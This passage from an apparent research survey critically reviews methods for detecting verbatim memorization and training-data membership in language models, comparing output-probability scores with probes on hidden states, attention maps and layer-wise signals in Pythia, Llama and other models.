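Classifiers given the next word's probability at every layer reached 78% to 85% accuracy, compared with 74% to 83% for those given only the final layer's probability. The other layers added between 0.7 and 6.5 percentage points, so the final probability alone provided 81% to 98% of the improvement over guessing. The word's ranks, which are meant to reveal candidate promotion, did much worse, and adding them to the probabilities slightly lowered accuracy in all four models. In BERT-Large, a classifier given only the tokens came within six percentage points of the best result.

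The labels make it hard to tell memorization from confidence. An idiom is labeled memorized if the model completed it correctly, so the classifier is predicting whether the answer is right, and confident answers are right more often. The two aren't separate here anyway, since a model that knows an idiom is confident because it remembers it.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, built a stronger detector from the same kind of information to test whether a model had already seen the problems in a mathematics benchmark. At the start of the answer, they recorded the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 at each layer, how concentrated these were, and how they changed from one layer to the next. A small neural network then classified these measurements. On problems in their original wording, the detector reached an AUC between 0.905 and 0.982 in four models. He and colleagues also report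 that the models committed to an answer earlier on problems they had seen.

However, the seen and unseen problems came from different benchmarks, because the unseen ones had to be newer than the models. If typical answers differ between benchmarks, the digit probabilities could separate the two groups without any memorization.

A second experiment avoids this by using the same problems throughout. He and colleagues took problems that the detector almost never flagged (2.2%) and fine-tuned a model on them, with more adjustable weights in each successive run. In the run with the most adjustable weights, the model completed 78.5% of the problem texts exactly, up from 17.8%, and the detector flagged 45.1%. Training on a text therefore changes the path through the layers, but the detector still missed more than half of the problems. Fine-tuning presumably also made the model more confident about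 them.

A recitation detector should therefore start from the final probability and use the earlier layers as a supplement. They are most likely to help when the probability at those layers differs from the final one. In Du and colleagues' model, a late reversal distinguished a memorized exception from an ordinary sum. Haviv and colleagues found a different kind of reversal when GPT-2 Medium completed factual statements correctly: the probability of the answer averaged 0.62 near the end, then fell to 0.21 over the last two layers, perhaps because most of the statements had several acceptable endings. A detector that used only the output would have missed the higher probability two layers earlier.

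## Do the signals hold for every kind of memorized text?

The signals work better for some kinds of memorized text than for others. Text that is largely predictable from its prefix leaves a clear pattern in the attention weights, and text with many copies in the training data is also fairly easy to recognise. Memorized text that appeared only a few times in the training data is harder to detect, and very few results cover code or recall with some of the words changed. Studies that pool all extractable text hide these differences, because most extractable text is heavily duplicated.

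### Three categories

Prashanth and colleagues sorted Pythia's extractable samples by counting how often the 32-token continuation occurs in the training data and by checking for simple templates:

| Category | Rule | Example | Copies | Share of Pythia 12B's memorized samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recite | At least six copies | A blogger's "regular guy's view of life, food, cocktails, fitness, and fun" | 52 | 83.7% |
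| Reconstruct | Fewer copies, and the text repeats a short phrase or counts upwards | 28-63, 28-64, 28-65, 28-66 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Recollect | Everything else | An encyclopedia entry on Revava, a settlement in the West Bank | 2 | 13.3% |

(The shares here come from the paper's counts. The percentages it prints for this model don't match those counts.)

A detector that caught every Recite sample but missed all other memorized samples would have a recall of 84% on the full list. The number of Recollect samples grows fastest with model size. Pythia 12B has 13.5 times as many as Pythia 70M, but only 4.3 times as many Recite samples.

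Prashanth and colleagues set the threshold at six copies because memorized and unmemorized text differed most in perplexity at that point. Among heavily duplicated sequences, the two groups had nearly the same perplexity, so the model's confidence was a poor indicator of whether it could recite a given sequence.

Prashanth and colleagues supported their division of memorized text into three categories by trying to predict which sequences Pythia would memorize, using features such as copies, rare tokens and perplexity. A separate logistic regression for each category generally predicted memorization better than a single regression for all the text, and better than an equally complex model whose three groups were chosen by an automatic search. The exception was the Recollect category, where precision was low.

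The features that predicted memorization also differed between categories. Additional copies made a Recollect candidate more likely to be memorized but hardly affected Recite candidates. An unusual prefix made memorization more likely in the other categories but not in Reconstruct. It probably helps because the same text nearly always follows it, so the prefix identifies that text, whereas a template can continue from an ordinary prefix.

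This is good evidence that different things make different texts memorable, but not that the model recalls them in different ways, because every feature except perplexity describes the text or the corpus. Recollect is also a mixed category. One of its examples is a passage from the Gospel of Luke with only four exact copies, although the Pile surely contains many other translations of it. Much of the Recollect code follows templates that the two simple rules miss.

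### Sorting attention maps

Dentan and colleagues asked whether these categories look different inside the model. They took samples of 64 tokens and saved the attention weights from Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. For each pair of tokens $i$ and $j$ in layer $l$, they then combined the heads, for example by keeping the largest weight:

$$P_l[i,j] = \max_h A_l^h[i,j]$$

Half of their classifiers used the average instead. Either method reduces Pythia 12B's 1,440 attention tables to 36, one per layer. A small convolutional network then assigns each stack of tables to a category. It slides small filters over its input, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it appears. This suits attention tables because a repeated phrase produces a diagonal line that moves when the phrase moves.

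Dentan and colleagues wanted to compare taxonomies rather than build a detector. They built 54 candidate taxonomies from rules about the number of copies, templates, code and overlap between prefix and suffix. A network will confuse two categories that look alike in the attention maps, so they trained networks for each taxonomy on 4,000 samples per category and tested them on 2,000. They ranked the taxonomies by minimum F1, the F1 score of the worst category, so that high scores on other categories could not make up for a poorly recognised one.

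The winner has three categories: non-memorized, Guess and Recall. Guess contains memorized samples that follow a template or whose suffix largely repeats the prefix. Dentan and colleagues measured this repetition with ROUGE, a family of scores for the overlap between two texts, and set the threshold at 0.5. This roughly means that half of the suffix appears in the prefix in the same order, or that half of its three-word runs appear there. Recall contains all other memorized samples.

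| Categories | Minimum F1 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-memorized, Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect | 64.7% | 79.6% |
| Best taxonomy with four categories | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Non-memorized, Recite, all other memorized text | 80.8% | 85.1% |
| Non-memorized, Reconstruct, all other memorized text | 87.7% | 90.7% |
| Non-memorized, Guess, Recall | 89.0% | 89.9% |

The new taxonomy's higher score isn't just due to having fewer categories. Random guessing would give 25% with four categories and 33.3% with three. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the older taxonomy scores 53 and the new one 84.

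Nearly all the improvement comes from merging Recite and Recollect. The new Guess rule contributes little, since the older template rule with three categories gives a minimum F1 only 1.3 points lower and a slightly higher mean.

The contest also favours categories that are visible in the text. A program can separate Guess from Recall perfectly without looking inside the model, because the rule that separates them only compares the prefix with the suffix. The number of copies in the training data isn't visible in the text. The 89.0% therefore shows that attention maps reveal repetition, which is unsurprising because models copy by attending to earlier occurrences.

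Detecting recitation depends more on how well the network separates non-memorized text from the rest. The minimum F1 is 89.0% and the mean is 89.9%, so the F1 for non-memorized text can't be above about 92%, even with equal numbers from each category. Dentan and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier given only the words, so it isn't clear how much of this score requires attention weights.

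### Early layers for Guess, late layers for Recall

To find which layers distinguish each category, Dentan and colleagues traced the network's decisions back to individual attention weights. They kept the weights that pushed the network towards the correct category but not towards the others.

- For Guess, the early layers matter most, with a peak at layer 6 of Pythia 12B. The important weights form diagonal lines that connect parts of the suffix to matching parts of the prefix.
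- For Recall, the last layers matter most, with a peak at layer 36. The important weights lie just below the main diagonal, where each token attends to the few tokens before it.
- For non-memorized text, the middle layers matter most.

Dentan and colleagues suggest that a prefix triggers only a few of the memorized tokens directly, and that the model uses short-range connections to fill in the words between them. This is plausible, but their method only shows what the small network relies on, which may differ from what Pythia relies on. Testing the explanation would require disabling these attention weights separately for Guess and Recall samples, which they leave to future work.

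A detector that uses only late layers might therefore miss Guess samples, and one that uses only early layers might miss Recall samples. Missing Guess samples may be acceptable, since a list of consecutive numbers hardly counts as a leak.

### No warning before the text appears

The network's input includes the suffix, so it can only classify finished text. Only 528 of the 2,080 usable entries in each table, about a quarter, exist after prefill. The diagonal lines that mark Guess connect the suffix to the prefix, so they can't appear until the model has written at least part of the suffix.

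Dentan and colleagues also haven't shown that the classifier works on the text a monitoring system would process. Their non-memorized samples are passages from the Pile, so the suffixes are mostly words the model would not have generated itself. A real system would have to distinguish recitation from the model's own novel output, which is generally more predictable to the model than those passages. The classifier may be partly detecting the difference between expected and unexpected words, and that difference would be smaller in a real system.

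### Is rare text recalled differently?

The Recollect category had an F1 of 64.7%. Dentan and colleagues conclude that it isn't a distinct form of memorization and that each of its samples belongs with Recite or Reconstruct, whichever it resembles more. They also suggest that memorizing a text after only a few exposures may be an illusion.

The score doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It is far above the 25% expected from guessing. Dentan and colleagues also deliberately used little data and short training so that only obvious patterns would count, which means a fainter pattern could still exist.

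Their results also suggest that attention maps contain some information about the number of copies. The network had a minimum F1 of 80.8% with the taxonomy that separates only Recite from other memorized text. Templates can't explain this, because they make up only 18% of the memorized samples with fewer than six copies in Pythia 12B. By my calculation, a network that recognised templates but couldn't otherwise distinguish rare from duplicated text would have a minimum F1 below 60%. But licences and website boilerplate dominate the duplicated text, so the network may be recognising subject matter.

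*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* found a difference between rare and duplicated text during training. The study used Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights and excluded code and templates. For each model, it compared 32 Recite sequences, 32 Recollect sequences and two control groups of 32 sequences that the model could not recite, one of duplicated text and one of rare text.

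Every training step changes the weights a little, and each source of that change can raise or lower the loss on a given sequence $x$. The study splits the effect into three factors:

$$\text{change in loss on } x = -\|\Phi(x)\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi(x), u)$$

Here $u$ is the part of the update that comes from one source, such as a copy of $x$ or the rest of the training data, and training subtracts $u$ from the weights. $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged over the step. The source helps the model learn $x$ if the cosine is positive and makes it forget $x$ if the cosine is negative.

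In Pythia 1B, updates from a sequence's own text had an average cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 for Recite, about 0.25 for Recollect and about 0.18 for the control groups. So training on either kind of memorized text is unusually effective at teaching the model that text. From step 256 onwards, the cosine between the rest of the training data and Recite sequences was negative and kept falling, while the cosine with Recollect sequences stayed around zero.

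According to the study, other training data constantly overwrites Recite sequences, so the model needs many copies to relearn them. The model retains Recollect sequences from few copies because other data doesn't overwrite them. Most of the overwriting happens in the lowest layers, and it is weaker in larger models.

The Recollect group contains only rare sequences that the final model can still recite, so it excludes any that other data had overwritten. Because of this selection effect, the result may describe which rare texts survive training rather than a separate way of storing them. The updates were also simulated by inserting the sequences into a late training batch, with part of the optimizer's state omitted or estimated. The averages are rough because each group has only 32 sequences.

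### Can both findings be true?

Both findings can be true because Dentan and colleagues examined attention in the finished model, while *Don't Forget!* examined how training changes the weights. Two passages can have different training histories and still depend on the same attention heads when the model recites them.

There is some evidence from Pythia 1B that Recite and Recollect sequences depend on the same attention head in the first layer. Disabling that head left only five Recite sequences and one Recollect sequence extractable, out of 64 memorized sequences in total. It also raised the loss on the control text by about 0.25, equivalent to a 28% rise in perplexity, so the head does more than support recitation.

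The same search found no such head in models of 1.4 billion weights or more, and the smallest model that Dentan and colleagues used has 2.8 billion. So nobody has shown both the shared head and the similar attention maps in the same model.

If recall works similarly for rare and duplicated text, a probe trained on famous licences might also detect a rarely seen email. But no study has shown that a probe transfers from duplicated to rare text. A simple test would be to train a probe on Recite sequences and measure its false-negative rate on Recollect sequences of similar genre and predictability.

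The training measurements can also help predict which sequences a model will memorize. At step 10,000, a linear classifier for Pythia 1B was 84.4% accurate with the loss alone and 90.6% with these measurements added. For Pythia 6.9B, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%. These measurements require gradients, so they are better suited to auditing training data than to monitoring output.

### Rare in the data, common in the language

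A sequence with few exact copies may still be easy to predict. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of "The murder was committed by" followed by "John Doe". The model may assign the name a high probability simply because it is a common placeholder.

They count a suffix $s$ as memorized from its prefix $p$ only if it passes two tests:

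$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The thresholds $m$ and $n$ are adjustable. The estimate of $P(s)$ is the average probability of the suffix after many prefixes drawn at random from the training data. If "John Doe" is likely after many unrelated prefixes, the ratio is low and the sequence fails the test.

Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorized under the usual definition failed the test in the largest OPT and Llama models studied. About 40% also failed in a benchmark of sequences that each occur only once in the training data. This supports part of Dentan and colleagues' suspicion about Recollect, since some text that seems to be remembered from a single exposure is just common wording. But about 60% of the benchmark sequences passed, so the suspicion can't explain all of them.

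The measure doesn't replace the Guess category. A suffix such as "28-67, 28-68, 28-69" is very unlikely after a random prefix and very likely after "28-65, 28-66", so it would pass both tests even if the model had never seen the list. Conversely, a disclaimer that appears on thousands of unrelated websites could fail even though the model has stored it word for word. Careful labeling would require checking for both common wording and overlap with the prefix.

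Tiwari and colleagues tested their ratio by retraining a small GPT-2 model 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of removing the sequence, which is reasonable support from a small experiment. The sequences all ended in a name or similar entity, so we don't know whether the result extends to whole paragraphs.

### Completing text that was not in the training data

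A model can also complete a passage that is absent from its training data, at least by the usual definition. Under that definition, a passage is a member of the training data if the two share at least one n-gram, a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. If $n$ equals the length of the passage, the training data must contain the whole passage verbatim.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this definition. They trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete exactly from the first. They then deleted these sequences from the training data and trained new models on the rest, which still completed about 40% of them. When a stricter filter also removed text sharing shorter n-grams with the sequences, the models completed about 1%.

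Some of the passages the new models produced had near-duplicates or shorter fragments still in the training data, and others were simple patterns such as "Part IV | Part V | Part VI". *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren't Explicitly Trained On*, a poster on the same work by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, describes the passages as mostly simple patterns and templates.

They then deliberately made models complete unseen text. One target was a news story about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They cut it into short fragments, surrounded these with random tokens, and fine-tuned a model on the result. Other versions dropped tokens or switched the case of letters. The models could complete the story after about ten training steps, even though no long run of its tokens appeared in the fine-tuning data. This worked in Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

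These cases make it harder to score a detector. Suppose the model outputs a passage that differs by one word from the copy in its training data, and a probe flags it. Labels from an exact search would count this as a false alarm, although the model is recalling stored text. If the labels instead depend on whether the model can complete a passage, a numbered list counts as a positive example even though the probe should ignore it. Searching for near-duplicates and excluding templates would fix many of these labels.

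The reassembled news story is a more interesting test because its wording is in the weights, but the model never saw it as continuous text. If Slonski's probe detected it, the probe would be responding to stored wording in general. If not, someone could use scrambled training data to hide a passage from the probe. None of the detector studies described so far includes this test.

### Near misses, paraphrases and code

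The strict 32-token label excludes near misses, and it isn't very stable. *Don't Forget!* could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that the public list marks as extractable. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences between hardware and software. For some passages, the label may depend on which computer runs the test.

Liu and colleagues use a more tolerant definition. A completion $g$ is r-similar to the true suffix $s$ if

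$$\frac{\text{lev}(g, s)}{\max(|g|, |s|)} \le 1 - r$$

where lev is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. At $r = 0.9$, a 25-token completion can have two such changes. Graded labels of this kind would show whether an internal signal weakens gradually as the output departs from the original or disappears at the first changed word.

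Anyone worried about copied content may want to detect paraphrases too, even though they aren't strictly recitation, but most probes can't be expected to detect them. Rupa and Andy used paraphrases as their non-memorized examples, which effectively trained their probe to ignore them. Slonski's probe gave a very low score to a rewritten speech that followed other rewritten versions. *ISACL*, however, reports results on non-literal copying, using signals from the prompt.

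Code is an even larger gap in the evidence because models memorize it so often. Prashanth and colleagues found that Pythia models memorized a larger share of code than of ordinary language in all three categories and at every model size. One memorized list of standard Java methods had 18,963 copies. Slonski excluded the GitHub data when training the probes because its patterns differ from those of ordinary text, and *Don't Forget!* also filtered out code.

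Dentan and colleagues tried treating memorized code as a separate category, alongside non-memorized text and all other memorized text. The minimum F1 was 75.6%, well below the result for Guess and Recall. This makes sense, because memorized code includes both boilerplate with thousands of copies and short templates that a model can continue without remembering them.

The table below shows what each study tested. An empty cell means I know of no separate result for that kind of text. F1 values marked "at least" come from the taxonomy in which that kind of text was a separate category.

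| Study and signal | Highly duplicated or famous | Template or repetition | Rare | Code | Near-verbatim | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slonski, activations | Nearly 100% accuracy | False alarms on disclaimers | | | Flagged website text with changed details | Score of 4 out of 100 in one test |
| Rupa and Andy, hidden states | Positive gap on licences | | | One passage, at chance in one layer | | Served as negative examples |
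| Dentan and colleagues, attention maps | F1 at least 80.8% | F1 at least 89.0% | F1 64.7% | F1 at least 75.6% | | |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, attention entropy | | | | | | |
| Haviv and colleagues, logit lens | 78–85% accuracy on idioms | | | | | |
| *ISACL*, signals from the prompt | | | | | | Tested on non-literal copying |

The column for rare text has only one result, from a classifier that works only on a finished passage. Prashanth and colleagues point out that rare text is the category to study for privacy, because a model may reveal personal information that appeared only a few times in its training data.

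## Do internal signals detect more than output probabilities?

Internal signals outperform simple output scores by a wide margin in several published tests. But most of these tests measure membership rather than recitation, and they usually compare a classifier trained on internal signals with a fixed formula applied to output probabilities. A classifier trained on output probabilities is a much stronger baseline, and none of the studies in this section compares one with a probe on passages that a model can recite.

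### Scores from the output alone

Suppose a text has $T$ tokens and the model gives the token at position $t$ a probability of $p_t$. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t$$

Perplexity, $e^L$, ranks texts in the same order and has the same AUC.

Repetitive text has a low loss whether or not the model has memorized it. The compression-normalised loss, $L/Z$, corrects for this by dividing the loss $L$ by $Z$, the size of the text after a standard program such as zlib has compressed it. (Some versions use perplexity instead of $L$.) A list of consecutive numbers compresses well, so its small $Z$ offsets its low loss. But the compressor has no information about English, so $L/Z$ doesn't correct for the low loss of a common phrase such as "free of charge".

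For Min-K% Prob, let $M$ be the set of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The score is

$$\text{Min-K\%} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\log p_t$$

For example, a model might give nine tokens of one text a probability of 0.99 and the tenth 0.01, and give all ten tokens of another text 0.625. Both texts have an average loss of 0.47, but with K set to 20, the first scores −2.31 and the second −0.47. Greedy decoding would recite the second text, because a token with more than half the probability is always the top choice. It would get one token of the first text wrong.

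The entropy of the next-token distribution doesn't depend on which token actually comes next:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log_2 p_t(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 3.8 bits. The loss on a token with probability 0.5 is the same in both cases, so a detector that uses only the loss can't distinguish them.

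### Training a classifier on the whole distribution

*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) used this lost information. Its classifier, LOS-Net, receives the 1,000 highest probabilities at every position, sorted by size, along with the probability and rank of the token that appears in the text. LOS-Net is a small transformer with about a million weights and needs no access to hidden states.

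They tested it on BookMIA, a set of excerpts from books that were or weren't in a model's training data. All excerpts from a given book went into either the training set or the test set, so LOS-Net couldn't succeed by recognising a book. These are the AUCs:

| Detector | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | Llama 13B | Llama 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.674 | 0.763 | 0.762 | 0.892 |
| Compression-normalised loss | 0.500 | 0.608 | 0.619 | 0.808 |
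| Min-K% Prob | 0.688 | 0.773 | 0.754 | 0.896 |
| Comparison with a second model | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.949 |
| Transformer trained on the actual tokens' probabilities and ranks | 0.796 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.876 |
| LOS-Net | 0.907 | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.956 |

The detectors in the last two rows learn from the same labels, so the gain of 0.08 to 0.16 shows how much the rest of the distribution adds. Loss or Min-K% Prob can therefore perform poorly even when the output holds useful information, because their formulas may discard most of it.

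### The fall in entropy as memorized text begins

In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) gave 32 tokens of training text to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and averaged each model's entropy at every token position over 10,000 sentences. Entropy fell when a model began a continuation it had memorized in full, and rose sharply when it began one it got entirely wrong.

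The labels probably create part of this change, which looks like a switch that a detector could watch for. A sentence counts as memorized only if the model gets every token after the prompt right, and as unmemorized only if it gets every one wrong. This test doesn't apply to tokens inside the prompt, so the selection favours easy words in memorized text and hard words in unmemorized text only from token 33 onward. In unmemorized text, the first token after the prompt was much rarer on average than the token before it, as we would expect from this selection.

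Changing the prompt length would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the experimenter gave the model the first 48 tokens of the same passages and the fall moved to token 49, the fall would reflect the scoring rule rather than the start of recall.

Selection can't easily explain everything, because entropy was already lower inside the prompts of memorized sentences. The fall in entropy at the boundary shrank as the models grew, but the rise for unmemorized text did not. A detector that relied on the fall would therefore get a weaker signal from a larger model, and it would also respond to copied text and numbered lists.

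### What the last hidden state adds in theory

The model computes its next-token probabilities $p$ from the final hidden state $h_L$, using the same output step that the logit lens applies to earlier layers. An ideal detector that reads $h_L$ could apply this step itself and compute the entropy or any other function of $p$, so it can never do worse than a detector that sees only $p$. Computing the loss also requires the next token. With greedy decoding, this is the top-ranked token, but when the detector scores a given text, it must receive the token as an additional input.

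The reverse is nearly true too. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$, with rows $w_i$ and $w_j$ in the output matrix,

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(h_L)$$

Pythia 1B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its hidden state has 2,048 entries. The token probabilities therefore give far more equations than there are unknowns, so someone with the output matrix and exact probabilities can generally solve for the normalised final hidden state. This means the last layer adds almost no information to the full output distribution. Any advantage of internal signals must come from earlier layers, attention weights, or a form that is easier for a classifier to use.

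The text and the weights together determine every hidden state, including those in the earlier layers, so a reader with unlimited computing power could recompute them all. The practical question is how much a small probe can learn from a few hundred or a few thousand labelled passages. A hidden state gives the probe more information than a single loss value, but also many more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

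A fair comparison would test both detectors on the same labelled passages, with the model processing them in the same context. The output detector should also be trained on the same labelled examples as the probe. Both should classify at the same point in the text, because a loss computed over a finished passage uses words that aren't available to a probe on the prompt.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues came close to these conditions on a different task, detecting wrong answers. Across three data sets and two models, LOS-Net had an average AUC of 0.80, against 0.79 for probes on hidden states. The probes were better on one data set with Llama 3 (0.77 against 0.73) and worse on another (0.81 against 0.91). These results show that a classifier trained on output probabilities can match a probe, though they don't directly test the detection of memorized text.

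### Two thousand measurements per text

Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, report some of the largest gains for internal signals. Their detector, memTrace, tests for membership. It condenses the model's processing of a text into a long list of statistics, 2,085 of them for Pythia 1B:

- Attention accounts for 705. They include the entropy of each head and the share of attention that goes to the previous token.
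- Confidence accounts for 650. They include the entropy of the next-token prediction at each layer and the gap between the top two tokens.
- Changes between layers account for 431. They include the distance $\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|$ and the cosine similarity of the two states.
- The other 299 cover the sparsity of activations, the movement of the average hidden state as the text goes on, and behaviour at particular positions.

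A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the text. The abstract reports an average AUC of 0.85, but the 42 results in the main table average 0.825. The results for Pythia 1B show the pattern. The table includes two output scores and MIA-Tuner, which fine-tunes the model itself to answer whether a text was in its training data.

| Text | Loss | Min-K% Prob | MIA-Tuner | memTrace |
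|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR: Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MIMIR: PubMed Central | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| MIMIR: Hacker News | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| MIMIR: GitHub | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| WikiMIA | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| BookMIA | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Only memTrace rises above chance in the first three rows. But this result doesn't isolate the contribution of hidden states, because memTrace's confidence statistics include those of the final output. The confidence group ranked first in importance on every data set except GitHub. The random forest also trained on 80% of the labels, while Loss and Min-K% Prob used none. The comparison lacks a trained classifier that uses only the final output, such as a random forest or LOS-Net.

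One result does favour the internal signals. When Makhija and colleagues used the statistics of one layer at a time, the middle layers of Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B did best and the final layer did worse. But each layer's statistics cover attention and hidden states as well as confidence, so the final layer's result doesn't reflect output probabilities alone.

Their explanation of the signal is less well supported. They expected a model's confidence to be steadier on text it had seen. Instead, its entropy varied more from token to token, which they attribute to "recognition hot-spots" where the model suddenly becomes certain. That is possible, but they proposed it after their prediction had failed. A text that mixes stock phrases with names and dates would produce the same variation even if the model had not memorized it.

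### Could memTrace be detecting the text?

MIMIR takes its members from the Pile's training set and its non-members from the Pile's test set, with 1,000 of each per domain. This removes the most obvious differences between the groups. MIMIR also excludes any non-member that shares more than 80% of its 13-token sequences with the training data. If the members didn't go through the same filter, the two groups could differ in how much boilerplate they contain.

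The effect of a stricter filter is consistent with that worry. When the overlap limit went from 80% to 20%, the AUC on GitHub rose from 0.67 to 0.81 for Pythia 70M and from 0.77 to 0.85 for Pythia 6.9B. Makhija and colleagues take this as a sign that overlap makes seen and unseen text harder to tell apart. Overlap does have that effect, but a stricter filter also makes the non-members a less typical sample of code.

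Large Pythia models memorize much more than small ones, yet on Hacker News the AUC was 0.82 for Pythia 70M and 0.83 for Pythia 6.9B. A difference in the texts themselves could explain why the AUC barely changed with model size. On Wikipedia, the AUC rose from 0.65 for the smallest model to 0.87 for Pythia 410M, which is closer to what we would expect if the AUC reflected memorization.

A test with altered passages is evidence against the simplest confound, that the classifier detects subject matter. After a second model replaced about 15% of the words in each passage, the classifier recognised only 26% of the altered Wikipedia members with Pythia 70M and 15% with Pythia 1B. A detector of subject matter would have kept flagging most of them. But the classifier could still be relying on subtler differences in wording, which the replacement might have removed. Running the same random forest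 on a Pythia model with random weights, the control that Rupa and Andy used for their probes, would be much more informative.

Zaree and colleagues' attention classifier also reached an AUC of only 0.61 on MIMIR's Wikipedia text with Pythia 6.9B, compared with 0.89 for memTrace. The methods use different features and may have been tested on different versions of the benchmark, but the gap is large enough to justify an independent replication.

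### Running the model with and without the document

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) treats membership in the training data as a practical problem for the many systems that retrieve a document, add it to the prompt and ask the model to answer from it. If the document was also in the training data, the model might recall it from its weights instead, and the answer could look the same either way.

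Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring, runs the model twice. In one run, the prompt contains the document along with a request to continue a passage. In the other, the model gets the request without the document. At each selected layer $l$, the method takes the hidden state of the last token from both runs and measures the shift between them along one direction:

$$\text{shift}_l = (h_l^{\text{with}} - h_l^{\text{without}})\cdot v_l$$

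The direction $v_l$ is the one along which these shifts vary most in a calibration set of 100 documents, so choosing it requires no membership labels. A logistic regression then classifies the document as a member or non-member, using the shifts from 10 to 23 layers and a few measurements of the output.

On 250 WikiMIA passages, the method's AUC averaged 0.84 across nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, ranging from 0.71 to 0.95. The best likelihood score for each model had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.60. But the method also compared two runs and was trained on labels, while the likelihood scores came from a single pass over the document with no such training, so the difference can't be credited to hidden states alone.

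Yu and colleagues also ran a better-matched test. They gave a classifier two kinds of output measurements from the same pairs of runs, the difference in meaning between the two generated texts and how far the next-token distributions moved apart at each step. This classifier had an average AUC of 0.58. Removing these measurements from the full detector lowered its average AUC by only 0.003. These results are evidence that the hidden states were easier to use. But the output measurements were only a few summary statistics, and LOS-Net's results show that such summaries can lose a lot of information.

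Another baseline applied the logit lens to both runs and measured the gap between the resulting distributions at every layer. It averaged 0.86 across three models, against 0.91 for the shift method. However, the shift method scores 0.957 on Llama 3.1 8B in this comparison and only 0.778 in the main results, perhaps because the two used different sets of layers. If the main results are used for all three models, the shift method averages 0.87, practically the same as the logit lens.

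The most informative baseline may be a linear classifier on the final-layer hidden state, computed in one pass over the document. Its average AUC was 0.76, far above those of the likelihood scores. The gain could come entirely from training on labels and from using details of the output distribution that loss and Min-K% Prob discard. It doesn't show that the membership signal is missing from the output, because the complete output distribution contains nearly the same information as that hidden state.

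Yu and colleagues reported even higher scores, 0.97 to 0.98, when they used the labels to choose each direction $v_l$. These scores are probably too high because the 100 calibration documents were also among the 250 test documents, so the detector had already used the labels of 40% of its test set.

### Layer patterns and noise

The most useful layer differed between models. A single-layer classifier did best at layer 18 of 32 in Mistral 7B, layer 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, and layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. In a 14B Qwen model, layers 6 and 21 tied for the best result, while layer 27 had an AUC of 0.26. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model actively suppresses the signal at layer 27.

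Fifty passages are a small sample for that reading. With 25 in each class, an uninformative classifier would have an AUC between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of samples, and the study widened that range by picking the highest and lowest of up to 48 layers. The peaks of 0.84 to 0.90 are too high to be chance alone, but their exact positions may not be reliable. As with Rupa and Andy's probes, a score well below 0.5 can also come from a pattern that reverses between training and test passages.

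To test whether these layers matter, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states and measured how much the detector's AUC fell:

| Model | Layers with the best signal | Fall in AUC | Fall after noise in the earliest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25–31 | 0.02 | about 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 14–22 | 0.045 | about 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4–8 | about 0.4 | severe |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19–23 | 0.03–0.05 | severe |

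In Llama, adding noise to layer 28 alone had almost no effect (0.001), so the paper concludes that the information is spread over a block of layers. But adding noise to the whole block lowered detection by 0.02, which is about as much as results normally vary between test folds. Noise in the early Qwen block made detection collapse, but that block overlaps with the earliest layers, where noise ruined detection in every model because all later computation depends on them. A better control would add the same noise to an equally large block of late layers with a weak signal.

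Another test removed one layer's shift at a time from the detector's inputs. No removal lowered the AUC by more than 0.006, so the layers evidently carry overlapping information. A detector could use fewer layers, but someone would have to choose them again for each model.

### Old pages and new pages

Yu and colleagues date WikiMIA's members to before March 2017 and its non-members to February 2018 or later, so a passage about a 2022 election, for example, must be a non-member.

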